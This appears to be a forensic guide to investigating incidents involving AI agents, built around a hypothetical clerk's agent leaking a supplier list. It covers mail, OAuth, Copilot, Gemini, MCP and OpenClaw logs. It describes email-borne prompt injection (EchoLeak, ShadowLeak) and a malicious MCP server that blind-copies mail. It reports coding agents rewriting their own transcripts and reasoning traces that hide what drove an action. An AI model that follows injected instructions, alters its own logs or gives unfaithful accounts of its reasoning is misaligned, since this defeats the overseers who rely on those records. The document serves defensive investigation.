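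The client fields in the 09:14 message might point to the agent's connector, which would support the match already found between the Message-IDs in the log and the transcript.

The Send event can also suggest that an agent did not send the message. If the event shows a browser session on the clerk's own computer, and a complete transcript has no send call, the clerk probably sent the message by hand. The main exception is when the agent can control the browser.

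### The decision leaves no email record

Suppose the log shows that the agent opened an email from an unknown sender at 09:12, and the Send event follows at 09:14. These entries don't establish that the email caused the agent to send the list. They would be identical if the clerk had typed the request at 09:13, or if the agent had been following a stored note to send the list every Tuesday, because the model selects its tool calls outside the mail service.

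In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna, a forensics practitioner, says the missing evidence is in the text given to the model, the documents retrieved for it and the state of the software that coordinates its work. Many organisations don't keep these. Fortuna argues that crucial evidence can disappear before any conventional signal appears on a machine. This is true of evidence of why an agent acted, but less so of evidence of what it did, because the mail service can still record that the agent opened a message and sent another.

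Microsoft (2026) similarly says that individual signals of AI activity in its products can be observed but don't form a coherent account without some structure. In June 2026 it published a playbook for investigators, which TechInformed says covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that evidence of an incident can lie outside the mailbox. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email could cause the assistant to disclose data to an outsider. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports.

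After such an attack, an investigator could have found the incoming email in the delivery trace and the instructions in the message source. They would have found no outgoing email or Send event, because the data left in the web address of a link (Willison, 2025). Evidence of the loss would have been in web traffic. Copilot's audit records might have shown which emails and files it had used.

ShadowLeak was a vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that let an attacker use an email to steal data from a user's connected Gmail account. The recipient didn't have to open the email. The security company Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* explains that the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, where the customer's defences couldn't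 see it. Paganini (2025), in *ShadowLeak*, contrasts this with earlier findings in which the user's own program made the outgoing request by loading an image. A company's web logs might have captured that request, but ShadowLeak's came from OpenAI's servers.

SecurityBrief UK reports that the attack left no evidence in the logs of the user's machine or the company's network. The incoming email would still have been in Gmail unless someone deleted it. Google's servers had to handle the agent's requests for messages, so Google could have had records of them even if the customer's audit log did not list them. OpenAI was most likely to have a record of the outgoing request. An investigator who searched only for suspicious outgoing mail would have found none and might have wrongly reported that no data had left.

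### What email evidence can still settle

Skipping the email examination because an agent was involved would be just as wrong. If an email directed the agent, the mailbox is usually the best place to identify that email, its sender, its delivery time and its other recipients.

Investigators can start with the agent's bind records from before the harmful act, collect the Message-IDs, and read the source of each message. They can also start with a suspicious email and search the audit records for its Message-ID to see which clients accessed it. Message-IDs lost from the audit log may still be in the transcript, which may itself omit reads that the log recorded.

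Delivery times can rule out an email as the cause of an agent's action. If a suspicious message reached the mailbox at 09:20, it can't have caused the agent to send the supplier list at 09:14. An earlier delivery doesn't prove that the email was the cause, but checking delivery times reduces the number of candidates without relying on the agent's own records.

The recipient list may reveal further incidents. If the same email went to 30 employees and four had connected agents to their mailboxes, the team should preserve those four agents' records at once. Comparing what the four agents did may also help show whether the email had any effect, although different permissions, settings or user requests could explain differences in their behavior.

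Security teams often delete a malicious email from every mailbox as soon as they recognise it, and Google's investigation tool lets administrators do so from the search results. In an agent case, the team should first export the email's full source and recipient list. Google's search can't find data in messages already deleted from Trash, and the email may contain the only surviving copy of the instructions.

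The table sets out what each step can establish and where to look next.

| Examination step | What it proves | What it misses | Record that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message source and headers | The text of the message, including hidden text, and the trustworthy part of its route | Which text reached the model | Session transcript or the model provider's copy of the input |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Which domain authorised or signed the message | Whether a person or an agent sent it, and whether its content is safe | Send event with client fields, then the transcript; message source for the content |
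| Delivery trace | Arrival time, recipients and delivery status | Whether anyone opened the message, and data that left by another route | Mailbox read records; web traffic or provider logs |
| Inbox rules | Automatic handling that someone set up in the mailbox | Standing instructions to an agent | The harness's scheduled jobs and stored notes |
| Sign-ins | Which identity signed in, when and from which recorded address | What an agent did later with an existing token | Consent and token records, with the service's activity log |
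| Mailbox read events | Which messages a client accessed or which folders it copied | Repeat reads, throttled periods, local copies and some index lookups | Tool results in the transcript; Copilot's audit records where relevant |
| Mailbox search events | The query a person typed in Outlook, if the event was on | Searches through a connector | Search calls in the transcript |
| Mailbox send events | That the mailbox sent a particular message, and often through which client | Who or what directed the sending | The transcript's inputs and send call, matched by Message-ID |

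## Tracing the agent through sign-in, permission and connector logs

The mail service's entry for the 09:14 message may name the agent's application, but that alone doesn't prove the agent acted. Somebody could have stolen the agent's token, or the connector could have acted without a request from the agent. To check, investigators trace the agent's access from when it was granted to every service where it was used.

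### From the consent to the service

The search starts with the applications authorised on the clerk's account. Google Workspace and Microsoft's Entra ID both let an administrator list them, but the list covers only current access. If the clerk disconnected the agent on Tuesday afternoon, it could be gone from the list by Wednesday. A separate log holds the history. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log of the applications that users have authorised or revoked through OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens.

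An empty list doesn't rule out an agent, because some agents never appear on it. An administrator can grant software application-level access to every mailbox without involving the clerk, and an agent that controls the clerk's browser uses the clerk's own session.

The next step is to find out who consented, when, and to which scopes (the named permissions an application receives). Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending mail. If the clerk's agent had only a read scope, it couldn't have sent the 09:14 message through that connection, but it could still have leaked the supplier list by another route, as in the ShadowLeak attack. The date matters because an intruder had the clerk's password the week before. An intruder signed in as the clerk could have approved the application, and the consent record would still name the clerk.

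Permissions also change after the first consent. Goli argues that the evidence should show the permissions in force when the action occurred. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes one log that helps with this. It records the user, application, client ID and scopes for each access request Google allowed.

Investigators then trace the token. Access tokens are short-lived, so agent software usually also holds a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without the user's help. The clerk may have signed in once, in March, and the agent may have renewed its access ever since. Entra ID records these renewals in a log of non-interactive sign-ins, separate from the log of people signing in. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) searches that log by application ID to find users of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's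 tool for building agents. It also searches the activity log for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface that many connectors use to reach mail and files. Both searches work for other agents' IDs, but the Graph log is available only if the organisation was already exporting it.

Google's sign-in log is less useful here because it does not record which system the user signed in with, according to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*. The OAuth log can record each call an application makes, including the method and the response size in bytes. A 40-megabyte response at 09:12 would suggest that the agent had copied much more than a few short emails. Google provides these call records only in its Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Standard and Plus, and Cloud Identity Premium editions. A firm on another edition can see that the clerk authorised the agent but not what the agent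 then requested.

The investigator last checks the audit logs of every service the agent could reach, which may include a file store, a calendar and a customer database as well as the mailbox. Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026) announced in April that more of its logs would include details of the actor, resource and device. Administrators can filter log requests by OAuth client ID, according to a Google update reposted by Devicebase, so an investigator can search multiple logs for the same agent.

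The team should convert the entries to one time zone before putting them in order. Google's console displays times in the browser's time zone, while many exports use UTC. During British summer time, 09:14 on the clerk's clock is 08:14 UTC. An hour's error could make an email that arrived after the message look like its cause.

### How the identifying fields can mislead

Many users and sessions may share an application ID, and anyone using a stolen token will appear under the same ID. The application's name is weaker evidence because it is only a display name. Push Security's *Investigating user delegated OAuth tokens in Google Workspace* calls the application's client ID the closest thing to a unique identifier, but found no way to tell from Google's reports who had published an application.

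The client string, or user agent, is a short text that describes the calling program, such as a browser's name and version. The program sets this text itself, so an intruder can copy a genuine one. A generic string such as "python-requests" could come from a home-made agent, an IT department's script or an intruder.

A network address is most useful for telling the agent from the clerk when the agent runs in a provider's data centre, because their addresses should differ. An agent on the clerk's laptop will normally share an address with the clerk's browser. Google warns that the address in its OAuth log may belong to a proxy or VPN, and that an event no user directly triggered may have no address.

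Scopes show what a token allowed, not what anyone did with it. They are better for ruling an action out than for proving it.

Entra ID gives each token an identifier that also appears in the Graph activity log, so investigators can use it to link an action to a particular sign-in. However, a stolen copy of the token has the same identifier. Each renewal also produces a new identifier, so one agent's work over a morning may be spread across several tokens. A "session" in these logs normally means a sign-in session, which can cover many agent sessions, each with its own transcript.

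Logs still don't label agents explicitly in a consistent way. *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting*, an unofficial guide to Microsoft's logging, lists a missing "Is Agent" filter in Entra's sign-in log among the problems administrators may meet. Google's OAuth log has a "User approved" field, which is "True" if the user approved an agent's action and blank otherwise, so a blank doesn't show that the user refused or was even asked.

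Investigators learn more from these fields by comparing them. If the agent's usual application ID appears with a new address and a new client string, someone may well have stolen its token.

### Stolen tokens in the Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. The network company Cloudflare used it to let visitors contact the company and had connected it to Salesforce, the customer database where Cloudflare keeps its support cases. In August 2025, an intruder used tokens belonging to Drift integrations to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

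The *Trust Center* of Salesloft, which owns Drift, summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens there.

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed reconstruction from its logs. The intruder logged in with the integration's credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the kinds of data in the account. Over the next few days, the intruder counted records, studied how support cases were organised and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August, a login came from a new address at 11:11:23. A bulk export of the case text started 33 seconds later and took just over three minutes. The intruder deleted the export job at 11:15:42.

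Cloudflare says the deletion concealed the primary evidence, but its team reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also found that deleting jobs had not affected the logs, and advised victims to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the intruder had run.

A search by application or integration user would have shown this activity as Drift's. None of these reports describes the chat agent as taking part, and the thefts would have worked just as well with tokens from software without a language model.

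The network addresses were the clearest sign that someone else was using the tokens. Salesloft published the addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from and told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Investigators had to compare exact addresses because one of the intruder's addresses belonged to AWS, where Drift also ran. A genuine Drift address would not have proved the activity was legitimate, since an intruder inside Drift's systems might have been able to use the tokens from there. Investigators could determine that only from Salesloft's records.

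Larsen and colleagues labelled two of the client strings malicious, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", but listed two generic Python strings without that label. The sequence of requests is more informative than the strings, because a chat agent answering website visitors has little reason to count every customer account or to delete an export job seconds after it finishes.

The case also shows why the search has to cover every connected service. When Google first published its findings on 26 August, Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that on 9 August the intruder had also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

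The Message-ID match found earlier between the mail log and the agent's transcript is good evidence that the clerk's 09:14 message was not sent with a stolen token. If it had been, the mail log could still have named the agent's application, but we would not expect the transcript to contain a send call with that Message-ID.

### What Microsoft records about Copilot

Companies that run both the assistant and the mailbox can log much more of what the assistant does. If an organisation has auditing on, Microsoft automatically creates an audit record called CopilotInteraction when someone uses one of its Copilot assistants. The record includes the user, the time, the version of Copilot and the program where it was used, such as Outlook. It can also include the ID, name and version of a custom agent.

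The AccessedResources field lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used for its answer. It can also show whether Copilot read, created or modified each item and whether the attempt succeeded. Copilot's use of a file is logged as a Copilot interaction, not as ordinary file access by the user, so an investigator who searches only for file-access events will miss it. A separate list of plug-ins contains "BingWebSearch" if Copilot drew on the public web.

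Two flags can help the team work out what directed the assistant. XPIADetected marks an item in which Microsoft detected a "cross prompt injection attack", its term for indirect prompt injection. JailbreakDetected marks a user's prompt that tried to get around the assistant's restrictions. If either flag is true, the team should preserve the item or prompt at once. A false value is only weak evidence that the content was harmless, because detectors miss some attacks. EchoLeak, for example, worked partly by getting past a classifier meant to catch indirect prompt injection.

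The audit record does not include the text of the conversation. Its Messages field contains an ID for each message and a flag that marks it as a prompt or a response. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, also found that the audit entry shows which files a conversation involved but not what anyone wrote.

Microsoft stores the text of Copilot interactions in compliance records inside the user's mailbox. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that some extracted records had an empty preview field but still contained the full response in Base64, an unreadable encoding that any standard tool can reverse. An empty preview therefore doesn't mean that the message was empty or deleted. Investigators can also request the interactions through the aiInteractionHistory programming interface.

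Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, may show the audit record alongside the chat text. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says one of Purview's tools "attempts to retrieve the chat text", so it may not always succeed. Microsoft also says Purview's Activity Explorer displays prompts and responses only if the viewer has the right permissions and the organisation has the right policies. A team that can see only the audit details should check its permissions before reporting that the text no longer exists.

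If the clerk's agent came from another company, there may be no such record. Microsoft logs other companies' AI applications under different record types, AIAppInteraction and ConnectedAIAppInteraction. It logs the first type, and some cases of the second, only if the organisation has turned on pay-as-you-go billing, and it keeps those records for 180 days. A search for CopilotInteraction would find nothing about an agent like OpenClaw on the clerk's laptop.

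### When the audit log was wrong

Even a detailed audit log can omit information that it is documented to include. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could report a file's contents without the audit record naming the file. Korman noticed this while testing a product that relied on the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the omission could happen by chance in normal use.

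Korman reported the flaw, and Microsoft rated it "important" and said a full fix would be out on 17 August. Microsoft did not assign it a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software flaws. By Korman's account, Microsoft first said this was because customers didn't have to do anything to receive the fix, and then said it was because the flaw was not rated "critical". In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

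Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, and the audit record listed the files again. A file's absence from a Copilot record made before 18 August 2025 is poor evidence that Copilot didn't use it. Most of those records have now passed their default retention period, so the problem mainly affects exported copies, such as those used in a lawsuit.

Datadog also found that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log did not record four kinds of change to Copilot Studio agents. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its detailed conversation logging, shared it or published a new version without creating the documented log entry. Microsoft had fixed all four by early October, but in later tests the audit log again missed some or all changes to the sign-in and conversation logging settings. Microsoft's engineers could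 not reproduce the problem, and it remained when Datadog Security Labs published its findings in March 2026.

If an agent doesn't require sign-in, conversations with it don't produce CopilotInteraction records either, because those records require an authenticated user. An investigator could then lack records of both the change that exposed the agent and the conversations that followed. A test of the logging should allow for late entries. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that entries were missing.

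### What Google records about Gemini

Google divides the evidence among several logs. Its *Gemini for Workspace log events* page describes one that shows who used Gemini, when, in which service and for what kind of action, such as summarising an email thread. The page lists no field for the prompt or the response. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* says the history goes back up to 180 days, but no earlier than 20 June 2025.

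The user named in an entry in this log may not have asked for anything, because Gemini produces some summaries and suggestions without a request. Google classes events as "inactive" when it doesn't consider the user to be actively engaging. The log also distinguishes creating an automated workflow from running it, which helps if the workflow ran while its owner was away.

To find out which content Gemini read, investigators have to check the logs of the services that held it. Google (2024) added an "item content accessed" event to the Drive log for each file Gemini reads to answer a user, and Gmail has a similar event for messages. Because the documented fields of the Gemini log don't include a file or message ID, investigators have to match its entries to those in Drive and Gmail by user and time, which becomes unreliable if the user made several requests in the same minute.

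Whether the prompt survives depends on where the user typed it. Google (2025) made conversations in the separate Gemini app searchable in Vault, its tool for legal and compliance searches, but said it retained no prompts or responses from Gemini inside Workspace apps such as Gmail. According to a Google announcement reposted in TaxHeal's *Google Vault now supports retention rules and litigation holds for Gemini app*, administrators can now also set retention rules and legal holds that override a user's deletion of a conversation in the Gemini app, but not for Gemini's features inside other apps. If the clerk had typed the request into Gmail's side panel, the firm might have a record that Gemini read the emails but no copy of the request.

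Until recently, an action by a workflow in Google Workspace Studio appeared under the identity of the workflow's owner. Google (2026) announced in August that new workflows would act under their own names by default, and that Drive and Gmail audit events would include the workflow's identifier and owner. The change doesn't yet cover existing workflows, so an email sent by an older one may still look as if its owner sent it.

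### What an MCP log adds

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as "send email". The harness sends the server the tool's name and arguments. The server then makes its own request to the email service and returns the result to the harness. Some organisations also install a gateway, a program between the harness and the servers that can log or block calls.

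A server's log can link the transcript to the service's log. It may show that a call arrived, what arguments it had and which message ID the service returned. A gateway's log is independent of the harness and can also record blocked calls, which never reach the service and so don't appear in its log.

Goli recommends that a policy layer, not the model, decide whether to allow each action and record the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. A gateway is a natural place to do this. In the clerk's case, such a record could show whether a person had approved a message to an outside address at 09:14. Neither the mail log nor the consent record can establish this.

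The designers of an MCP server decide what it logs, and some servers log very little. A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it has no record of the request that the server then makes to the outside service. A dishonest server can make that request differ from what the agent asked for.

### An altered tool in the postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, somebody published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating it, and that its own services were unaffected. The security company Koi discovered that, from version 1.0.16, the package secretly blind-copied each outgoing email to an outsider.

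The code published in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) shows why the agent's own records would have looked normal. The send tool accepted a recipient, a subject, the text and a few optional details, but it had no field for a blind copy, so the model could neither request one nor see that the server had added one. The server's log and the success message it returned to the agent both contained just the recipient, the subject and the message ID, so an investigator could have matched the transcript to the log perfectly and still missed the theft.

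The blind copy was part of the server's request to Postmark, so both Koi and Postmark told users to check their email logs. The intended recipient's copy would not normally show the blind address. A search of the company's mailboxes could also have missed it, because the messages went out through Postmark rather than an employee's mailbox.

Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but in version 1.0.18, whose code Snyk reproduced, the ordinary send tool added the blind copy and the tool for template-based emails did not. A company that used only templates with that version may have lost nothing this way.

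Relying on the version number in a log can make a harmful release look harmless. Snyk's copy of the package file for version 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14, and the server reports its version to the harness as 1.0.0. The package is no longer on npm for comparison, so investigators should save and hash the installed code before anyone follows the usual advice to uninstall it.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess that 20% were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives just over 1,643 downloads in total and dates the malicious version to 17 September. Snyk found the package gone from npm by 25 September. Koi's warning about tools that copy mail "for months" doesn't fit the malicious version's short time on npm,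 although installed copies would have kept working after the package was removed.

In the Drift thefts, the activity was logged under an agent's integration, although the agent may have done nothing. Agents using postmark-mcp did send the emails, but the connector disclosed them to the outsider. To check for a similar connector in the clerk's case, the team can compare the recipients in the agent's send call with those in the mail service's record. If the call listed only a supplier but the service also delivered a copy to an outside address, the connector or a rule in the mail system may have added that address.

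### Log patterns and the explanations they leave open

| Log pattern | Explanations still open | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The service names the user and no application | The user acted by hand; an agent controlled the user's browser; an intruder had the password; the service left the application field empty | Client string and address, then agent software on the user's machine |
| The consent record names the user, but there is no later activity | Nobody used the access; the firm's licence doesn't include call records; the records have expired; an intruder gave the consent | Licence and retention period; sign-ins around the time of consent |
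| The agent's application ID appears with an unfamiliar address | Someone stole the token; the provider added servers; traffic passed through a proxy | The provider's published addresses, then the transcript |
| The agent's application ID and usual address appear, but the transcript has no matching call | The transcript is incomplete; a subagent or another session acted; an intruder was inside the provider's systems | Other transcripts and the provider's own logs |
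| The agent's application ID appears and the transcript has a matching call | The user asked for the action; an email or stored note directed it; a scheduled job started it | Everything that reached the model before the call |
| A Copilot record doesn't name the file in question | Copilot didn't use the file; the audit log omitted it, as it could before the August 2025 fix | The text of the response in the mailbox's compliance records |
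| A Gemini entry names the user, but there is no prompt | The user made a request that Google didn't retain; Gemini acted on its own initiative; a workflow ran | Event category and feature source, then Vault if the user was in the Gemini app |
| The transcript and MCP log agree, but the service shows an extra recipient | The MCP server added it; a rule in the mail system added it; the agent requested it in a field that neither log records | The server's installed code, the tool's list of inputs and the mail rules |

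## Reading the agent's own records

The mail service's log doesn't show who or what told the clerk's agent to send the supplier list at 09:14. Any surviving record of that is probably in the files the harness wrote while the agent was running. Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw explains what those files contain and how to read them.

### How the researchers identified OpenClaw's files

Gruber and Hilgert first searched OpenClaw's source code for places where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine and saved an image of its disk. They saved another image after each action, such as installing OpenClaw, sending the agent a message or adding a calendar event. A script compared each image with the previous one and listed the files and folders that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp.

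The researchers filtered out unrelated changes by the operating system, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. This technique, called differential forensic analysis, links a file to the action that produced it. An investigator who knows from the study where OpenClaw keeps the history of its scheduled jobs can go straight to that file on the clerk's laptop.

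The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and leaves out network traffic, companion devices and working memory. If the clerk's laptop has a newer version, the investigator can install it on a spare virtual machine, repeat the few actions that matter and compare the disk images in the same way.

### Five groups of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's traces into five groups, with nicknames such as "the brain" for reasoning and "the hands" for actions.

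| Group | Main OpenClaw sources | What to look for in the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text and changes of model in the transcript | Anything the model wrote about the list before sending it |
| Configuration | Settings file and its backups, instruction files, credentials | Whether the agent had a tool for sending mail that Tuesday |
| Knowledge | Daily notes, long-term memory, user profile, search database | A stored note about sending the list |
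| Communication | Messages in the transcript, channel settings, received attachments | A request from the clerk, and what the agent told the clerk afterwards |
| Actions | Tool calls and results in the transcript, job histories, subagent registry | The send call and its result |

Knowledge is separate from configuration because it builds up while the agent runs, and the agent often writes it.

The groups are most useful as a checklist. Gruber and Hilgert tested them on traces that other researchers had reported for AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app, and all the traces fitted. For AutoGen, the reasoning and action groups were empty, partly because AutoGen had dropped its logging and partly because the earlier researchers hadn't treated reasoning or structured tool records as evidence to look for. The test is only weak evidence that five groups are enough, because it covered two systems and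 relied on published reports.

### Finding the right transcript and pairing the calls

OpenClaw stores each session as a text file with one record per line. The first line gives the session's ID, start time and working folder. Each later line has its own ID and that of a parent entry, so an investigator can follow the sequence without relying only on timestamps. A session can include many requests, each with its own run ID.

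An index file links each session's readable name to its transcript. It's a convenient place to start, but it doesn't include deleted sessions, so the investigator should also list everything in the folder.

The next step is to match each tool call with its result by their shared ID, which is safer than matching by position because a model can request several tools at once. If the agent ran a command on the computer, the result may include how long the command took and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

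A call alone doesn't show that the requested action happened. If the send call's result has an error flag, the message may never have gone out, so the investigator has to check the mail log. If the result is missing, the program may have stopped midway, or somebody may have removed the line. OpenClaw can also hold risky calls until a person approves them, so the result may be missing because nobody answered the approval request.

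Suppose Tuesday's transcript starts at 09:11 with the clerk's request to summarise new mail. The agent searches the inbox, opens an email from an unknown sender at 09:12 and sends the supplier list at 09:14. The result of the 09:12 call contains the email's text, which includes a request for the list, while the clerk's request doesn't mention it. The email is therefore a strong candidate for what directed the agent, but a stored note could have contained the same request, so the investigator has to rule that out before treating the email as the cause.

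### Separating what the user saw from what OpenClaw stored

How much of the transcript the clerk saw depends on the model. For models that put tags around their reasoning and their answer, such as Google's Gemini, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer. It doesn't enforce this filter for models with built-in support for reasoning, so their users may see more. The transcript records any change of model during a session, so the investigator can check whether OpenClaw was enforcing the filter at 09:14.

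An entry labelled "user" may have come from another agent rather than a person. When the main agent hands a task to a subagent, the task appears in the subagent's transcript as a user message. An investigator who opened only that file might mistakenly report that the clerk had asked for the list to go out. They should also check the main transcript for the call that started the subagent. That call includes the task and the new session's ID. The index may also name the parent session.

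Messages from outside chat services can be easier to attribute. OpenClaw stores Telegram messages with a header that gives the sender's name, account ID and the time. If two people could write to the agent, the header should show whose account sent each message, though someone else may have been using that account.

Scheduled jobs are defined in a file, and each job has a separate history. Some jobs run inside the main session and others in their own sessions, so the transcript of the clerk's conversation may not include them. The investigator should compare every job's run times with 09:14, even if that transcript seems to explain the message.

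### Recovering earlier notes and settings

The notes on the laptop today may differ from the notes the agent had on Tuesday. When the agent reads or changes a file with its own tools, the transcript keeps the text it read or changed. If the agent read its daily notes at 08:58 and somebody deleted a line at noon, the deleted line is still in the result of the 08:58 call. An investigator can rebuild much of a file's history by working through these calls in order, but the transcript doesn't record changes that people made in an ordinary editor.

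OpenClaw's backup copies of its settings include the time of the last change. The most recent copy dated before 09:14 is the best guide to the settings at that time. Comparing one copy with the next shows what changed, such as a new chat channel.

The lists of available tools in the runtime logs don't show which session they belong to. They usually appear just after a run begins, so the investigator can match them to a session by time, but this is unreliable if two sessions were active at once.

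### Finding missing or altered entries

Tool calls have the same IDs in the runtime logs as in the transcript, so an investigator can compare the two. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, the investigator should first search the subagent, scheduled and deleted sessions, because it may be in another file. If it isn't there either, somebody may have edited the transcript. A call that appears only in the transcript is less suspicious, because OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs quickly.

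Gruber and Hilgert have published a free program, artifact-examiner, that merges the logs, transcripts and settings changes into one timeline and flags these mismatches.

*Lab Notes* (2026), a personal blog, found no tamper detection in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and no protection beyond ordinary file permissions. An intruder who controls a developer's computer can therefore change or delete the logs without much skill.

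The agent may also be able to change its own records. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. With permission checks bypassed, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts. Gemini CLI refused because a filter blocked a type of command, not because anything protected the file.

When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved session and resumed it, each of the three harnesses passed the entry to the model as a user message in all eight of its runs. A forged entry can therefore mislead an investigator about what the user asked for and change what the agent does next.

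Someone who could read the mailbox and edit the clerk's transcript could add a fake send call to the transcript with a genuine Message-ID. A matching entry in the runtime logs would make this less likely, and a copy of the transcript saved to a separate system at the time would be better still.

Some deleted evidence survived in the same experiments. In all 15 runs checked for fetched content, the transcript still contained it after the task. Deleting a memory file didn't remove its text from the transcript. If the sender of a malicious email persuaded the agent to delete it afterwards, the transcript may still contain the email's full text.

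### What the transcript leaves out

OpenClaw doesn't save the model's complete input, but it sometimes keeps a report that lists the notes included in that input and the number of characters taken from each. If the report survives, an investigator can use it to check whether a recovered note is the right length, although two versions of a note can have the same length.

The report names the tools but leaves out their full descriptions. A dishonest tool supplier can use a description to mislead the model, so an investigator who suspects this needs the tool's own files or a copy of the input from the model provider.

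In long sessions, the transcript can also differ from what the model received. When the harness replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, it marks the place in the transcript, but the original messages can remain in the file after the model stops receiving them. Suppose the clerk wrote "never send anything outside the company" on Monday, and the harness summarised the conversation that night. If the summary omitted the instruction, the model didn't have it at 09:14 on Tuesday, even though the transcript may still contain it.

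Even with every input, an investigator couldn't always say why the agent chose one action over another. Gruber and Hilgert explain that identical requests can leave different traces because a model's output is partly random, the notes and files in its input change slightly between runs, and outside services return different results. In their tests, settings files, credentials and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, while reasoning, tool choices and the agent's own notes varied. An investigator can therefore expect to find the settings file in its usual place, but the absence of one expected trace of a request doesn't prove that nobody made it.

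### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and OpenClaw stores whatever the model provider returns. For some models this is the full text. The providers of Claude and Gemini return a summary instead, along with an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, informative and thorough, but a summary can still omit reasoning that matters to the investigation.

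Suppose the clerk's agent wrote, "The email asks for the supplier list, so I will send it." The email's request may not be what led the agent to act, because researchers have repeatedly found that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer.

In one common test, researchers give a model a question with a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently use the hint without mentioning it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models mentioned the hints they had used at rates often below 20%. An email in an agent's input could influence the agent similarly, so reasoning that doesn't mention an email is only weak evidence that the email had no effect.

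The reasoning can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who call such reasoning "performative". A paragraph in which the agent seems to weigh whether to send the list may have had no influence on the decision.

However, according to the same review, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. An agent that has to combine details from six emails probably depends on its written reasoning more than one that answers a simple question. Sending a file on request takes little reasoning, so the written reasoning in the clerk's case may be less reliable.

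*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that organisations increasingly use reasoning traces as audit logs, and that such audits are unsound if the traces don't reflect the model's computation. It adds that an attacker can write a prompt that leads a model to the attacker's conclusion through reasoning that looks sensible. An agent may therefore have been manipulated even if its trace looks normal.

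The agent's reasoning may also not match the action that follows. *Mind the GAP* includes a measure for cases where a model writes about an action's risk and then makes the forbidden tool call anyway. If the clerk's agent wrote that sending the list would be improper, the investigator still has to look for the send call.

A stronger test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies models that control vehicles and other machines, gives the example of a written decision to stay in lane. If researchers replace it with "turn right" and the planned path doesn't turn, the written decision wasn't controlling the path. An investigator could try something similar with an isolated copy of the clerk's agent, but only if they can edit its reasoning, which they can't do when the reasoning is encrypted.

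*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether the traces represent the model's decision process and to report the result. Investigators have at least as much reason to do this, since somebody's job may depend on the answer. The paper also points out that a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong. For example, the clerk's agent might write that the clerk had approved the message, and act on that belief, when the clerk had approved nothing. The user messages and approval records, unlike the reasoning, can settle whether the clerk gave approval.

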